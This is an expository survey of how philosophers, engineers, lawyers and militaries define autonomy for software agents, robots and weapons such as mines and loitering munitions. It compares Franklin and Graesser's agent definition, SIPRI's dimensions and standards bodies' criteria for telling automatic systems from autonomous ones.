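# Definitions of autonomy for AI agents and weapons

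## What it means to call a machine autonomous

In the loosest sense, an autonomous machine carries out a task without a person directing it as it works. This definition covers a robot vacuum cleaner, a driverless car, a program that writes software overnight and a missile that searches for its own target. Computer scientists, roboticists, philosophers, lawyers and soldiers all use the word, but they have not agreed on a single definition. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how far people see AI as the cause of an outcome, cites separate accounts of autonomy in philosophy, psychology, law, driverless vehicles and robotics, and finds no consensus.

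There is little agreement on what autonomy means, even within a single field. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and a United Nations expert group settled on wording for lethal ones in 2026. Yet Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find no broad agreement on what an autonomous weapon is.

### Autonomous from whom, in what, and where

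The word *autonomy* joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). Greek writers first applied it to cities. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a city-state had autonomy if it had the authority to make its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes how the word was later applied to churches that claimed independence from the Pope, and how Immanuel Kant then applied it in the eighteenth century to people who govern themselves by reason.

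In Greek usage, the context made clear that a city was autonomous from a foreign power in making laws and running its affairs. A city that bought its grain abroad could still be autonomous. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) traces engineers' use of the word to a contrast with conveyor belts and robot assembly lines, where a designer has fixed both the goal and the means in advance. Engineers dropped the details that the Greek context had supplied. "The vacuum cleaner is autonomous" is incomplete, like "Lyon is nearer". The reader also has to know from whom it is autonomous, in which function, and in what environment.

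In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) called autonomy in software agents a relational concept. He separated two kinds: an agent is autonomous from its environment if its behaviour is more than a reaction to whatever stimulus arrives, and it can also be autonomous from other agents. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) tied the relation to a particular goal and a resource that the goal requires. An agent that needs someone else for that resource depends on them. A delivery robot that steers itself through an office building but waits for a passer-by to press the lift button is autonomous from people in steering and dependent on them for lifts, and there is no further fact about whether it is autonomous overall.

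"From whom" usually means from the operator, the person who activates, directs or supervises the system, but it doesn't have to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intended it to work without a user's involvement, and allows the user to be another AI agent. A program that constantly takes instructions from another program, with no human involved, would then have little autonomy from its user but a great deal from people.

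The function matters because machines replace people in some parts of a job and leave them the rest. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. An ordinary vacuum cleaner already does the vacuuming, and the robot version replaces the owner in directing when and where to vacuum. The choice of function matters more in weapons. Lundgren and Wood regard a system that tracks a target a person has already identified as much less fraught than one that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person.

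*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a welding robot on a production line that adjusts its own motors by feedback, without anyone steering it. But engineers have designed the factory around it so that almost nothing unexpected can happen. The same arm would presumably be helpless on a building site, even with the same code. The textbook reserves the word "autonomy" for robots whose designers could assume less about the surroundings.

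A 2008 glossary for unmanned vehicles from NIST, the American standards institute, combines the three additions. It describes a system's "contextual autonomous capability" by the missions the system can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how independently of humans it can do so. Confusingly, the glossary's numbered levels of autonomy measure only independence from humans. The glossary defines autonomy itself as a system's own ability to achieve goals assigned by an operator or another system. This differs from the Greek idea of a city that makes its own laws, because the system's goals are set from outside.

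### Three dimensions of disagreement

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines autonomy as the ability of a machine to execute a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. SIPRI needed a usable definition for its survey of military robots and weapons, for which it built a dataset of 381 systems. The report sorts the disagreements among experts along three dimensions, which it credits to the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

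One dimension of autonomy is the command-and-control relationship between human and machine. With a human "in the loop", the machine needs a person's input at some stage before it can finish the task. With a human "on the loop", the machine can finish alone, while a person watches and can step in if something goes wrong. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Some systems move between these arrangements during a mission, depending on the surroundings or the rules of engagement.

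Autonomy can also refer to the sophistication of the machine's decision process, meaning how far it can control its own behaviour and cope with uncertainty. Engineers often describe machines as automatic, automated or autonomous, in rising order of sophistication. SIPRI reports that people have found it hard to determine which label fits a given system, and that experts dispute whether "automated" and "autonomous" differ in kind.

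The remaining dimension is the type of function that runs without a person. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a working paper that contributed to the 2017 study, divides the functions of a military system into five areas: moving, managing its own power and faults, working with other machines or people, gathering and analysing battlefield data, and using force. A system can be autonomous in some of these areas and not in others, as when a drone lands itself but a person decides on every shot.

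SIPRI prefers this functional view because human control and sophistication can vary between functions of the same weapon. A weapon may navigate unsupervised, using elaborate software, yet fire only on command. Calling the whole system autonomous is then, in SIPRI's words, "imprecise, if not meaningless". The institute therefore writes about autonomy *in* weapon systems and mostly avoids the term "autonomous weapons".

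SIPRI's scheme accounts for a machine's surroundings only indirectly, as the uncertainty a sophisticated machine must cope with. *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* (Alwardt and Krüger, 2016) gives the surroundings their own axis, alongside human control and what it calls system intelligence. Alwardt and Krüger admit that their scores are rough estimates, but almost any rescoring would still put an anti-personnel mine at the extreme end for absence of human control and at the very bottom for intelligence. The mine is therefore hard to classify if "autonomous" means both "unsupervised" and "intelligent".

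### Sense, decide, act

A physical machine that works without a person needs three capabilities, which engineers call sensing, deciding and acting. A robot vacuum cleaner has all three.

A machine's sensors, such as a bumper switch and a camera, collect raw data, and software turns the data into usable information, such as "obstacle ahead". Much of this software works by comparing incoming patterns with stored ones, and it makes mistakes that people do not. Boulanin cites an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for the eye to notice, and the software relabelled it as a library.

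The control system then selects an action, and here designs differ a great deal. Boulanin describes several, and it is easiest to imagine them all in the same cleaner:

- The simplest is a list of if-then rules: if the bumper touches something, turn left. The machine keeps no record of where it has been. A landmine works this way too, with a rule that if the weight on it falls within a certain range, it detonates.
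- A better cleaner adds a model of the world, in this case a map of the floor. The map lets it keep track of places its sensors cannot currently reach, but its designers have still fixed which action follows from which situation.
- A more elaborate cleaner could also carry a value function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is, and a procedure for searching through possible plans. It would predict where each route leads, score the results and take the best route, say the one that covers the most dirty floor before the battery runs down. Nobody need have foreseen the particular room.

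Unpredictability is a poor guide to which of these designs a machine uses. A designer can get a simple cleaning robot out of a corner by having it turn left or right at random. The robot then behaves differently in identical situations, but it is no more sophisticated. Boulanin also stresses that a machine that searches and plans may still be predictable, and that it does only what its program provides for, however complex the program is.

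Last, motors turn the wheels and the brush. The cleaner has moved, so its sensors now pick up something different, and the cycle starts again. Gammelli and colleagues, who name the stages See, Think and Act, explain that the cycle has to repeat because a plan is based on expectations. When those turn out to be wrong, for instance because someone has moved a chair, the cleaner uses new observations to correct the plan.

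In real machines, the loop usually consists of several loops. In the four-rotor drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, software examines camera images about 30 times a second, updates a three-dimensional map about twice a second, replans the route about 10 times a second and adjusts the flight about 200 times a second. So there may be no single moment when the drone "decides", which is another reason to ask about each function separately.

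### Seven systems

A thermostat runs the same loop when it reads the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. Few people would call it autonomous, and a definition that excludes it has to be based on some other feature that thermostats lack. The thermostat is one of seven systems that together cover most of the disputed cases.

- A thermostat, which holds a room near a chosen temperature.
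- An anti-personnel mine, which explodes under a person's weight.
- A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the Dutch Goalkeeper, which detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them.
- An anti-radar loitering munition, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal and then dives on the source.
- A drone that homes on a target its pilot has picked.
- A language-model coding agent, a program that uses a text-generating AI model to write, run and correct software at a user's request.
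- A learning robot that invents its own tasks and practises them.

Boulanin says that whether weapons like the gun and the loitering munition are autonomous depends on perspective. They could be considered semi-autonomous based on their relation to human operators, since some work under direct supervision. Their status is more debatable when judged by how well they make decisions.

### Why the definition matters

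The definition of autonomy in a law determines what the law covers. The American defence department counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can pick out and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Lundgren and Wood note that this includes missile interceptors and even landmines, which armies have had for decades. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. A treaty banning "autonomous weapons" would therefore prohibit many existing weapons under the American definition but none under the British one. Lawmakers face the same choice of definition in civilian law. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), refers to "some degree of independence of actions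 from human involvement", which excludes very little.

Alwardt and Krüger ask how anyone can control something without a common understanding of what it is. The question is fair, but shared wording does not produce a treaty by itself. In November 2026, two months after the UN experts had agreed on shared wording, a UN arms conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

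The definition of autonomy also affects who is held responsible for harm. According to Lundgren and Wood, philosophers and lawyers connect autonomy with a free agent who makes genuine choices, and such an agent can be responsible for them. Engineers mean only that a system executes its task without direct oversight. If a speaker calls a weapon autonomous in the engineers' sense and then treats it as autonomous in the philosophers' sense, the blame for a wrongly chosen target shifts from the people who designed, bought or launched the weapon to the weapon itself, which no court can punish. Alwardt and Krüger find it very hard to believe that robots will be held accountable the way people are in the near future. If they are right, someone has to determine which person is responsible, and it helps to know which functions ran unsupervised and who could stop them.

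Engineers need a definition of autonomy to know what to test. Lundgren and Wood argue that if an autonomous weapon is defined as one that keeps learning after launch, it could almost certainly never pass the reviews that international law requires before an army fields it, because it might rewrite the program that the reviewers examined. They object to including learning in the definition because doing so decides the legal question in advance.

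Software has a milder version of the problem. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, observe that developers use "agent" for systems that only call on tools, systems that pursue a long objective and systems that adapt over time, and that each kind needs different tests. In defining agents, OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The confusion also affects users. In a study by Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, some people misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

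Some experts would rather not call machines autonomous. SIPRI records the view of Stensson and Jansson that machines cannot be autonomous by definition, because the term implies philosophical qualities that no technology can have. It also reports that in 2012 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board considered defining levels of autonomy a waste of time and money, because people supervise every system to some degree and no weapon is fully autonomous, just as no sailor is. The comparison with sailors weakens the case for defining autonomy less than the board supposed, because a navy still has to decide what each sailor may do without asking, in which duties and in what waters, and has to decide the same for a gun.

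Lundgren and Wood would keep the word "autonomous" but stop searching for a single definition. They point out that a geneticist and a hunter can define a yellow Labrador quite differently and both do it well. They propose a broad base definition of an autonomous weapon, to which lawyers, officers or engineers add whatever their purpose requires, such as the level of autonomy, the functions concerned or the kind of target. The drawback is that two people who haven't said which definition they are using can disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous and both be right.

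## Software agents: acting over time on an agenda

In the 1990s, computer scientists debated autonomy mostly by debating what "agent" meant. According to Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, AI researchers had paid agents little attention until the mid to late 1980s. A few years later, one consultancy forecast an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Carl Hewitt remarked at a workshop that "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI. Wooldridge and Jennings did not think the lack of a definition mattered much in itself, since people can build useful software without one, but they worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term. Nwana (1996), in *Software agents*, complained that overuse of the word hid how varied the research was.

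Franklin and Graesser (1996) begin *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* with a conversation they often had, in which a friend hears that they work on autonomous agents and replies that agents sound just like computer programs. To answer this, they collected ten definitions of an agent and tried several of them on a payroll program, a clear example of an ordinary program.

### Ten definitions and a payroll program

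The broadest definition came from a textbook. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors. Franklin and Graesser object that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig would probably have accepted this, since their own examples of simple agents include a calculator's square-root function.

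Pattie Maes of MIT added the restrictions that autonomous agents inhabit a complex, changing environment and that they act in it to achieve goals or tasks they were designed for. Franklin and Graesser were not sure that this excludes a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day of each month. A company whose staff come and go is arguably a complex, changing environment. IBM's definition required software to work for a person or another program with "some degree of independence or autonomy", and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether the payroll program would qualify under that definition too. The European Union's AI Act now uses nearly the same phrase and has the same weakness.

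Other definitions were narrower, and some of them conflicted. A team at Apple required an agent to persist over time, to distinguish agents from subroutines, the small pieces of code that a larger program calls. But Genesereth and Ketchpel, whom Wooldridge and Jennings quote, allowed that agents "can be as simple as subroutines". Barbara Hayes-Roth at Stanford required reasoning. Michael Coen at MIT required dialogue and negotiation, which almost no standard program can manage. José Brustoloni required purposeful action in the real world, which excluded software altogether. The FAQ of a software agents mailing list declined to offer an "authoritative definition". Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition was based on the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs was too.

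Wooldridge and Jennings gave the most systematic list. In what they call the weak notion of agency, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language.
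- Reactivity: it perceives its environment, which may be the physical world, a user, other agents or the Internet, and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it does more than respond, and can take the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

Autonomy, for which Wooldridge and Jennings cite Castelfranchi, is only one part of their definition of an agent. They also describe a stronger definition, common in AI, in which designers build or describe the system in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

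Franklin and Graesser ask whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would count as an agent. The main obstacle seems to be pro-activeness, though a program that starts itself on payday looks a little like one that takes the initiative.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition, condition by condition

Franklin and Graesser started from two everyday uses of the word "agent". An agent can be someone who acts, or someone who acts in place of another person with permission, as an estate agent does. Anyone who acts for another also acts, so they set out to define the first sense. They listed some clear cases, including people, most animals, a mobile robot called Herbert and simulated creatures on a screen, and looked for what these had in common. They concluded that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over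 time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it senses later.

An agent has to be part of an environment, so the same machine can be an agent in one place but not in another. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, describes a thermostat's environment with a single variable, the temperature. An environment does not have to be physical; for example, Sumpy, a file-tidying program that Franklin helped write, operates in a computer's file system.

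To sense its environment, a system has to gather information without anyone feeding it input. Sumpy does this by issuing commands, such as one that reports its current directory.

Acting is harder to define. An action changes the environment, but Franklin points out that many changes, such as the motion of a planet, are not actions. When a hammer drives in a nail, the carpenter is the one acting. Likewise, the user acts when the program produces the pay cheques, and the program is only an instrument. Franklin says a thermostat does act. This condition is circular on its own, because Franklin also holds that only autonomous agents produce actions, so the other conditions have to distinguish the thermostat from the hammer.

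Acting "over time" means that the system keeps running. A software agent typically runs until it stops itself, whereas a payroll program, as Franklin and Graesser put it, "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again.

A system's agenda comes from what Franklin calls drives, the basic sources of motivation that evolution builds into animals and designers build into machines. Drives give rise to goals, and goals to subgoals. Franklin pictures a forest in which each tree has a drive at its root, and the leaves make up the agenda. A thermostat has one drive, to keep the temperature within a range, and this drive is part of its mechanism.

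The last condition requires an agent's actions to affect what it senses later. A thermostat that switches on the boiler will soon register a higher temperature. A payroll program also affects the world by issuing pay cheques, but these don't normally change the data it reads.

When Franklin and Graesser presented the paper, Charles Petrie pressed them for a version that could be applied to a given system. They responded with a sketch in which the environment is a dynamical system, with a set *X* of possible states and a rule *T* that turns each state into the next. With a single agent, *T* combines the agent's contribution, *A*, with everything else, *P*. In a heated room, *A* is the effect of switching the boiler on or off, and *P* includes the heat that leaks out through the windows. The agent's sensors return only a projection of *E*(*t*), the full state of the room at time *t*, meaning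 some of its variables. The thermostat senses the temperature but nothing about the furniture. In this notation, the last condition means that *A* must be able to change the variables that the agent senses. A full description of an agent also covers its possible actions, its drives and the mechanism that selects its next action.

Franklin and Graesser's verdicts on four familiar systems depend mostly on two of the conditions:

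| System | Senses and acts? | Runs over time? | Affects what it senses later? | Autonomous agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Only if input and output count | No | Not normally | No |
| Spell checker that runs on command | Only if input and output count | No | Not normally | Typically not |
| Spell checker that corrects text as someone types | Yes | Yes | Yes | Quite possibly |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

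The two spell checkers do the same job, so the task alone cannot determine whether a program is an agent. But the first one arguably meets the last condition, since it changes the document it will read on its next run, and fails only because it doesn't keep running. A payroll program can come closer to being an agent if it starts itself every month and adds each payment to a yearly total, which it consults the following month to work out tax. It then runs repeatedly, and its output affects its later input. Franklin and Graesser could accept this as a borderline case, since they expected from the start that their definition "must fail around the edges".

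### Autonomy without independence

Franklin and Graesser leave the word "autonomy" out of the body of their definition because they think a system that pursues its own agenda selects its own actions and therefore acts autonomously. They consider an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. They count it as autonomous, though borderline and useless, because consulting George and obeying him both serve its own drive. On the command-and-control dimension in SIPRI's report, the same agent would have almost no autonomy, because it needs a person's input before it can do anything else. Autonomy in Franklin and Graesser's sense depends on whether the drive is inside the system, so an operator can give every order without reducing it.

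Sumpy consists of four smaller agents, which wander through directories, compress files, back files up and put the program to sleep when the computer is busy. Some of them can suppress others' actions. Franklin and Graesser argue that a suppressed agent is still autonomous, like a person in jail or in a lift, because any environment limits what its inhabitants can do. Wooldridge and Jennings would presumably disagree, since they define autonomy as operating without direct intervention by "humans or others".

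### Classifying agents

Such a broad definition covers very different things, so Franklin and Graesser offer ways to sort them. One is a table of properties drawn from the definitions they had collected:

| Property | Meaning | Which agents have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds in good time to changes in the environment | All |
| Autonomous | Controls its own actions | All |
| Goal-oriented | Does more than respond to the environment | All |
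| Temporally continuous | Runs continuously | All |
| Communicative | Communicates with other agents, perhaps including people | Some |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour on the basis of experience | Some |
| Mobile | Moves itself from one machine to another | Some |
| Flexible | Does not follow a script | Some |
| Character | Has a believable personality and emotional state | Some |

A system could have all four universal properties without meeting the definition of an agent. The five optional properties can be combined in 32 ways, and each combination defines a class, such as mobile, learning agents. Several of the rival definitions then describe classes of agents. Wooldridge and Jennings defined communicative agents, Hayes-Roth defined reasoning agents, and IBM defined task-specific agents.

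The thermostat does not fit this table well. Franklin and Graesser count it as an autonomous agent, and they say that every autonomous agent does more than respond to its environment. But a thermostat only responds to the temperature. They could reply that its goal is to keep the temperature within a range, but then "goal-oriented" would no longer have the meaning that the table gives it.

They also propose a tree, modelled on the way biologists sort living things into kingdoms, phyla and classes:

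- Biological agents
- Robotic agents
- Computational agents
  - Artificial life agents, such as simulated creatures
  - Software agents
    - Task-specific agents, such as Sumpy
    - Entertainment agents, such as Julia, a program that wanders around an online text game and chats with the players
    - Computer viruses

The three main branches were chosen because even very young children distinguish living things, artefacts and abstract concepts. Whether a computer virus counts as an agent depends on which everyday sense of "agent" a definition starts from. A virus acts, but it does not act for the computer's owner with permission, so it would be hard to fit under IBM's definition.

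Franklin and Graesser suggest subdividing agents by how they select their actions, using a scheme borrowed from Brustoloni. A regulation agent, such as a thermostat, has a ready response to each input and neither plans nor learns. A planning agent works out what to do by solving the problem from scratch, drawing on past cases, using operations research methods or running a randomizing algorithm. An adaptive agent both plans and learns. This scheme comes closest to ranking agents by sophistication, and it includes the thermostat as the least sophisticated kind of agent.

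### Thermostats, bacteria and other people's goals

Franklin and Graesser accept that a bacterium, like a thermostat, satisfies the definition, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They concede that the class is probably too large to be useful, and say people should narrow it by adding properties to suit their purpose, as mathematicians define a very general kind of space and then study particular types. Lundgren and Wood's broad base definition of an autonomous weapon works the same way.

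This answer is consistent, but it does not settle the dispute, because people will choose different properties to exclude the thermostat. Russell and Norvig, for instance, reserve "autonomous" for systems whose behaviour depends on their own experience.

The requirement that an agent have "its own agenda" also excludes very little. It does not require a system to generate any goals for itself, since Franklin and Graesser, like Maes, include goals that another agent designed in. An agenda is a system's own if the drive operates inside the system, whether or not the system helped choose it. A thermostat therefore has its own agenda even though a householder sets the temperature. By the same reasoning, a payroll program seems to have one too, because its designer built it to pay the staff correctly. Franklin says that the user acts through the payroll program, but the householder could equally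 be said to act through the thermostat. The real difference is that the thermostat continuously responds to the room's temperature and affects it in turn.

Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts everything into agents and non-agents. One can think of a clock as an inanimate object or as a simple agent that moves its hands correctly without perceiving anything. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* uses a pocket calculator instead. One could describe it as choosing to display "4" when someone enters 2 + 2, but this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator".

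Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description has to mention attitudes such as beliefs and desires. They quote Yoav Shoham's remark that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent, which supplies current whenever it believes that we want some. But this description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler, mechanical one. A thermostat would presumably not qualify as an agent either, since "if the room is too cold, switch on the boiler" is about as simple as a description can be.

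The drawback is that the result depends partly on who is describing the system. Wooldridge and Jennings say that the more people know about a system, the less they need explanations of this kind. A program might therefore be an agent to its users and a mechanism to the engineer who wrote it. Wooldridge and Jennings add that even a complete technical description of a very complex system is of little practical use. For example, nobody explains why a menu appears on a screen by going through the computer's circuits. This dependence on the describer is tolerable for people who only want to explain or predict a machine's behaviour, but it would be awkward in a law, because whether the law applied to a machine could depend on how well each witness understood it.

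## Automatic and autonomous: four ways to draw the line

Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an autonomous agent, but most engineers would call it automatic. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) distinguishes automatic systems, which do exactly what their programs specify, from autonomous ones, which can make choices. This distinction isn't enough on its own, because a system that makes choices is still following its program. A chess program compares thousands of moves and picks one, but its code specifies every step of the comparison.

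People have distinguished automatic from autonomous systems in four main ways: by who made the system's rules, what surroundings it can handle, whether anyone can predict its actions, and whether it learns. Writers often switch between these criteria without saying so, which matters much more for neural networks than for simple devices such as toasters.

### Who made the rules

Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, borrows a distinction from fellow roboticist Tim Smithers. An automatic system steers itself and corrects for disturbances under laws that someone else gave it, while an autonomous system develops its own. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, likewise holds that "autonomous" should mean making one's own laws, not merely regulating oneself.

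A ship's autopilot is clearly automatic. It holds a heading against wind and current with nobody at the wheel, but the navigator chose that heading, and an engineer wrote the rule for moving the rudder when the ship strays from it.

Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, find a similar idea in the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued in the 1920s that machines follow human rules, which only humans can change. Ziemke and Sharkey apply this to a simple robot with three control modules, which drive it forward, turn it away from obstacles, and turn it towards light. The robot moves around without help, but its designer has fixed how each sensor reading leads to a movement. Several researchers, including Steels, concluded that an autonomous agent must be able to determine and adapt at least some of the mechanisms behind its own behaviour.

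A toy car trained by the researcher Meeden comes closer. It had to alternate between periods of approaching a light and avoiding it, and in some versions of the experiment nothing in its surroundings indicated which it should be doing. During training, the car's control network developed an internal way of keeping track of its current goal, which Meeden had not programmed.

However, Meeden had chosen the task, and the training procedure rewarded the car for reaching the light and penalized it for hitting obstacles. The car made its own "law" if that means the finished link between sensors and wheels, but Meeden made it if it means the system of rewards. The distinction between given and self-made laws does not specify how far back to look for a law's origin, and looking far enough back would rule out human autonomy too, since nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing.

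*Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) accepts the strict reading. It argues that a system with control over its own actions, which is how Franklin and Graesser's table explains "autonomous", is only automated, and that truly autonomous systems may not exist yet. If none exist, the definition could still be correct, but it would not help anyone classify the robots in a warehouse.

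Steels also connects intelligence with self-maintenance, which suggests another possible test: a rule is a system's own if following it keeps the system going. The electronic tortoises that Grey Walter built between 1948 and 1950 are a problem for this idea. They returned to their hutch to recharge whenever their batteries ran low, but Walter had wired in the reflex that made them do it.

### Structured and open surroundings

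Alwardt and Krüger use the environment to distinguish automatic from autonomous systems. Human control can't distinguish them, because a system that works through a list of instructions runs without intervention, as does one that copes by itself. They quote Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, who wrote in 2013 that automatic systems such as household appliances operate in a structured, predictable environment, while autonomous systems can function in an open one. In Alwardt and Krüger's scheme, a system that does everything without human input is automatic if its environment is predictable and autonomous if it isn't.

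*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) similarly says that autonomous systems must act intelligently in "dynamic, uncertain, and unanticipated environments". Its examples include a tractor that tills a field while avoiding ditches and fences, and a bricklaying machine that can build a wall in many situations and from many materials. Such machines must also detect when their goal conflicts with the rules they operate under, such as traffic laws and building codes, and fail gracefully. Smithers would presumably call these machines automatic, because they follow rules made by other people, even though they do so without help.

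The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two vocabularies that define autonomy differently. ISO 8373 (2021), the vocabulary for robots, defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the robot's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. This definition doesn't require open surroundings, so even a welding robot on an orderly production line has some autonomy. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the vocabulary for AI, calls a system automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and autonomous only if it can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. A driverless taxi that can serve only one mapped district would be autonomous under ISO 8373 but automated under ISO/IEC 22989.

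The environment criterion works well for a washing machine and a car in city traffic, but less well for a robot vacuum cleaner, a household appliance that must handle rooms its designers never saw and chairs that people keep moving.

The anti-personnel mine is harder to classify. Alwardt and Krüger give it the lowest score for complexity of environment because it stays in one place on a battlefield. But a mine can outlast the war, and the battlefield may become farmland again, with children and animals walking over it. The mine is then in an open, unpredictable environment and nobody controls it, so under Alwardt and Krüger's scheme it has become autonomous without changing. One could reply that an autonomous system has to cope with an open environment, and that a mine fails to do so when it explodes under a farmer. This is reasonable, but it makes competence the criterion.

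Chess causes the opposite problem. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) introduces autonomy by comparing a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess-playing robot, a football-playing robot and a driverless car. A chessboard is about as structured as an environment can be, with 64 squares and fixed rules, yet the chess robot regularly faces positions that no designer considered. The shuttle, which runs on a track, rarely meets an unforeseen situation.

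The word "unanticipated" also makes autonomy depend on the designers' foresight. Suppose two tractors avoid the same fallen tree in the same way, one because its designers had anticipated fallen trees and the other because its general planning software found a way round. Only the second tractor has dealt with something unanticipated. Boden's *Autonomy & Artificiality* describes two intuitions that help explain why this is confusing. A creature seems less autonomous when its environment controls what it does, and also when it follows a plan laid down in advance. A machine that responds closely to its surroundings is less open to the objection that it follows a plan, but it may seem to be controlled by its environment.

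### Foretelling the next action

The sequence "automatic, automated, autonomous" is based partly on predictability. According to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), "automatic" usually refers to simple mechanical responses, as in toasters, tripwires and mines. "Automated" refers to more complex rule-based systems, and the paper includes self-driving cars in this category. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves, learn by themselves or behave in ways that nobody can directly predict by inspecting their code, such as a robot that taught itself to walk.

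Scharre and Horowitz illustrate each step of this sequence with a thermostat. They call a mechanical thermostat automatic, a programmable one automated, and the Nest "learning thermostat" autonomous, though all three do the same job.

SIPRI reports that automatic machines cannot accommodate uncertainty in their environment, whereas automated and autonomous ones can. The defence analyst Andrew Williams separates automated from autonomous systems by their predictability. Anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output. With an autonomous unmanned aircraft, one can predict the overall activity but perhaps not the individual actions, which is close to the wording in British military doctrine. One might know that the aircraft will search a valley and return by noon, but not which side it will search first.

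The thermostats fit this distinction. Someone who reads a programmable thermostat's schedule can predict what it will do at seven on Tuesday morning. To predict what a learning thermostat will do, they would also need to know how the household has been adjusting it.

But knowing the rules is not always enough to predict even a very simple machine. An engineer who understands a mine perfectly cannot say when it will explode, because that depends on who walks past. For the mine to count as predictable, the observer must know its inputs as well as its program. An observer who knew both could run a copy of the program and see what it does, which would make almost any software predictable, however sophisticated. The main exception would be a machine that acts at random, like the cleaning robot stuck in a corner, but few people would call it autonomous because of its randomness.

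The criterion therefore has to mean that nobody can predict the action by reading the program without running it. Scharre and Horowitz's phrase about inspecting the code implies roughly this. But whether anyone can make the prediction depends on the program's length and the reader's skill, so the same program could change from autonomous to automatic when a more skilled engineer reads it.

The two meanings can diverge widely in artificial neural networks. A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal passing through it, and training adjusts these weights. Ziemke and Sharkey point out that if signals flow only from input to output and training has ended, the same input will always produce the same output. They call a robot with such a controller a "trivial machine". Yet a person looking at the weights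 of a large network of this kind has little chance of predicting how it will respond to a new picture, such as the altered lion.

### Learning before use and learning in use

Russell and Norvig say in their textbook that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts (what it has sensed). They imagine a clockmaker who knows that a customer will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to be the clockmaker's.

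Two insects illustrate the cost of relying on built-in knowledge. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest with nothing. The sphex wasp does slightly better. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an experimenter has moved the caterpillar a few inches in the meantime, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and it will do this dozens of times. So the wasp notices that the caterpillar has moved, but it does not learn that its plan is failing. (Real wasps vary. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, who made the trick famous, also tried it on a colony whose wasps stopped falling for it after two or three rounds.)

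Russell and Norvig want designers to give an agent some prior knowledge, since an agent that starts with none can only act at random. They also want the agent to learn enough to make up for whatever its designer got wrong.

This criterion works for the clock and the insects, but machines can learn either before or during use. Engineers often train a system and then fix its weights before deployment. Such a "frozen" system learns nothing more in use, while other systems keep learning. People call both kinds "learning systems", but only the second can correct a wrong assumption after deployment.

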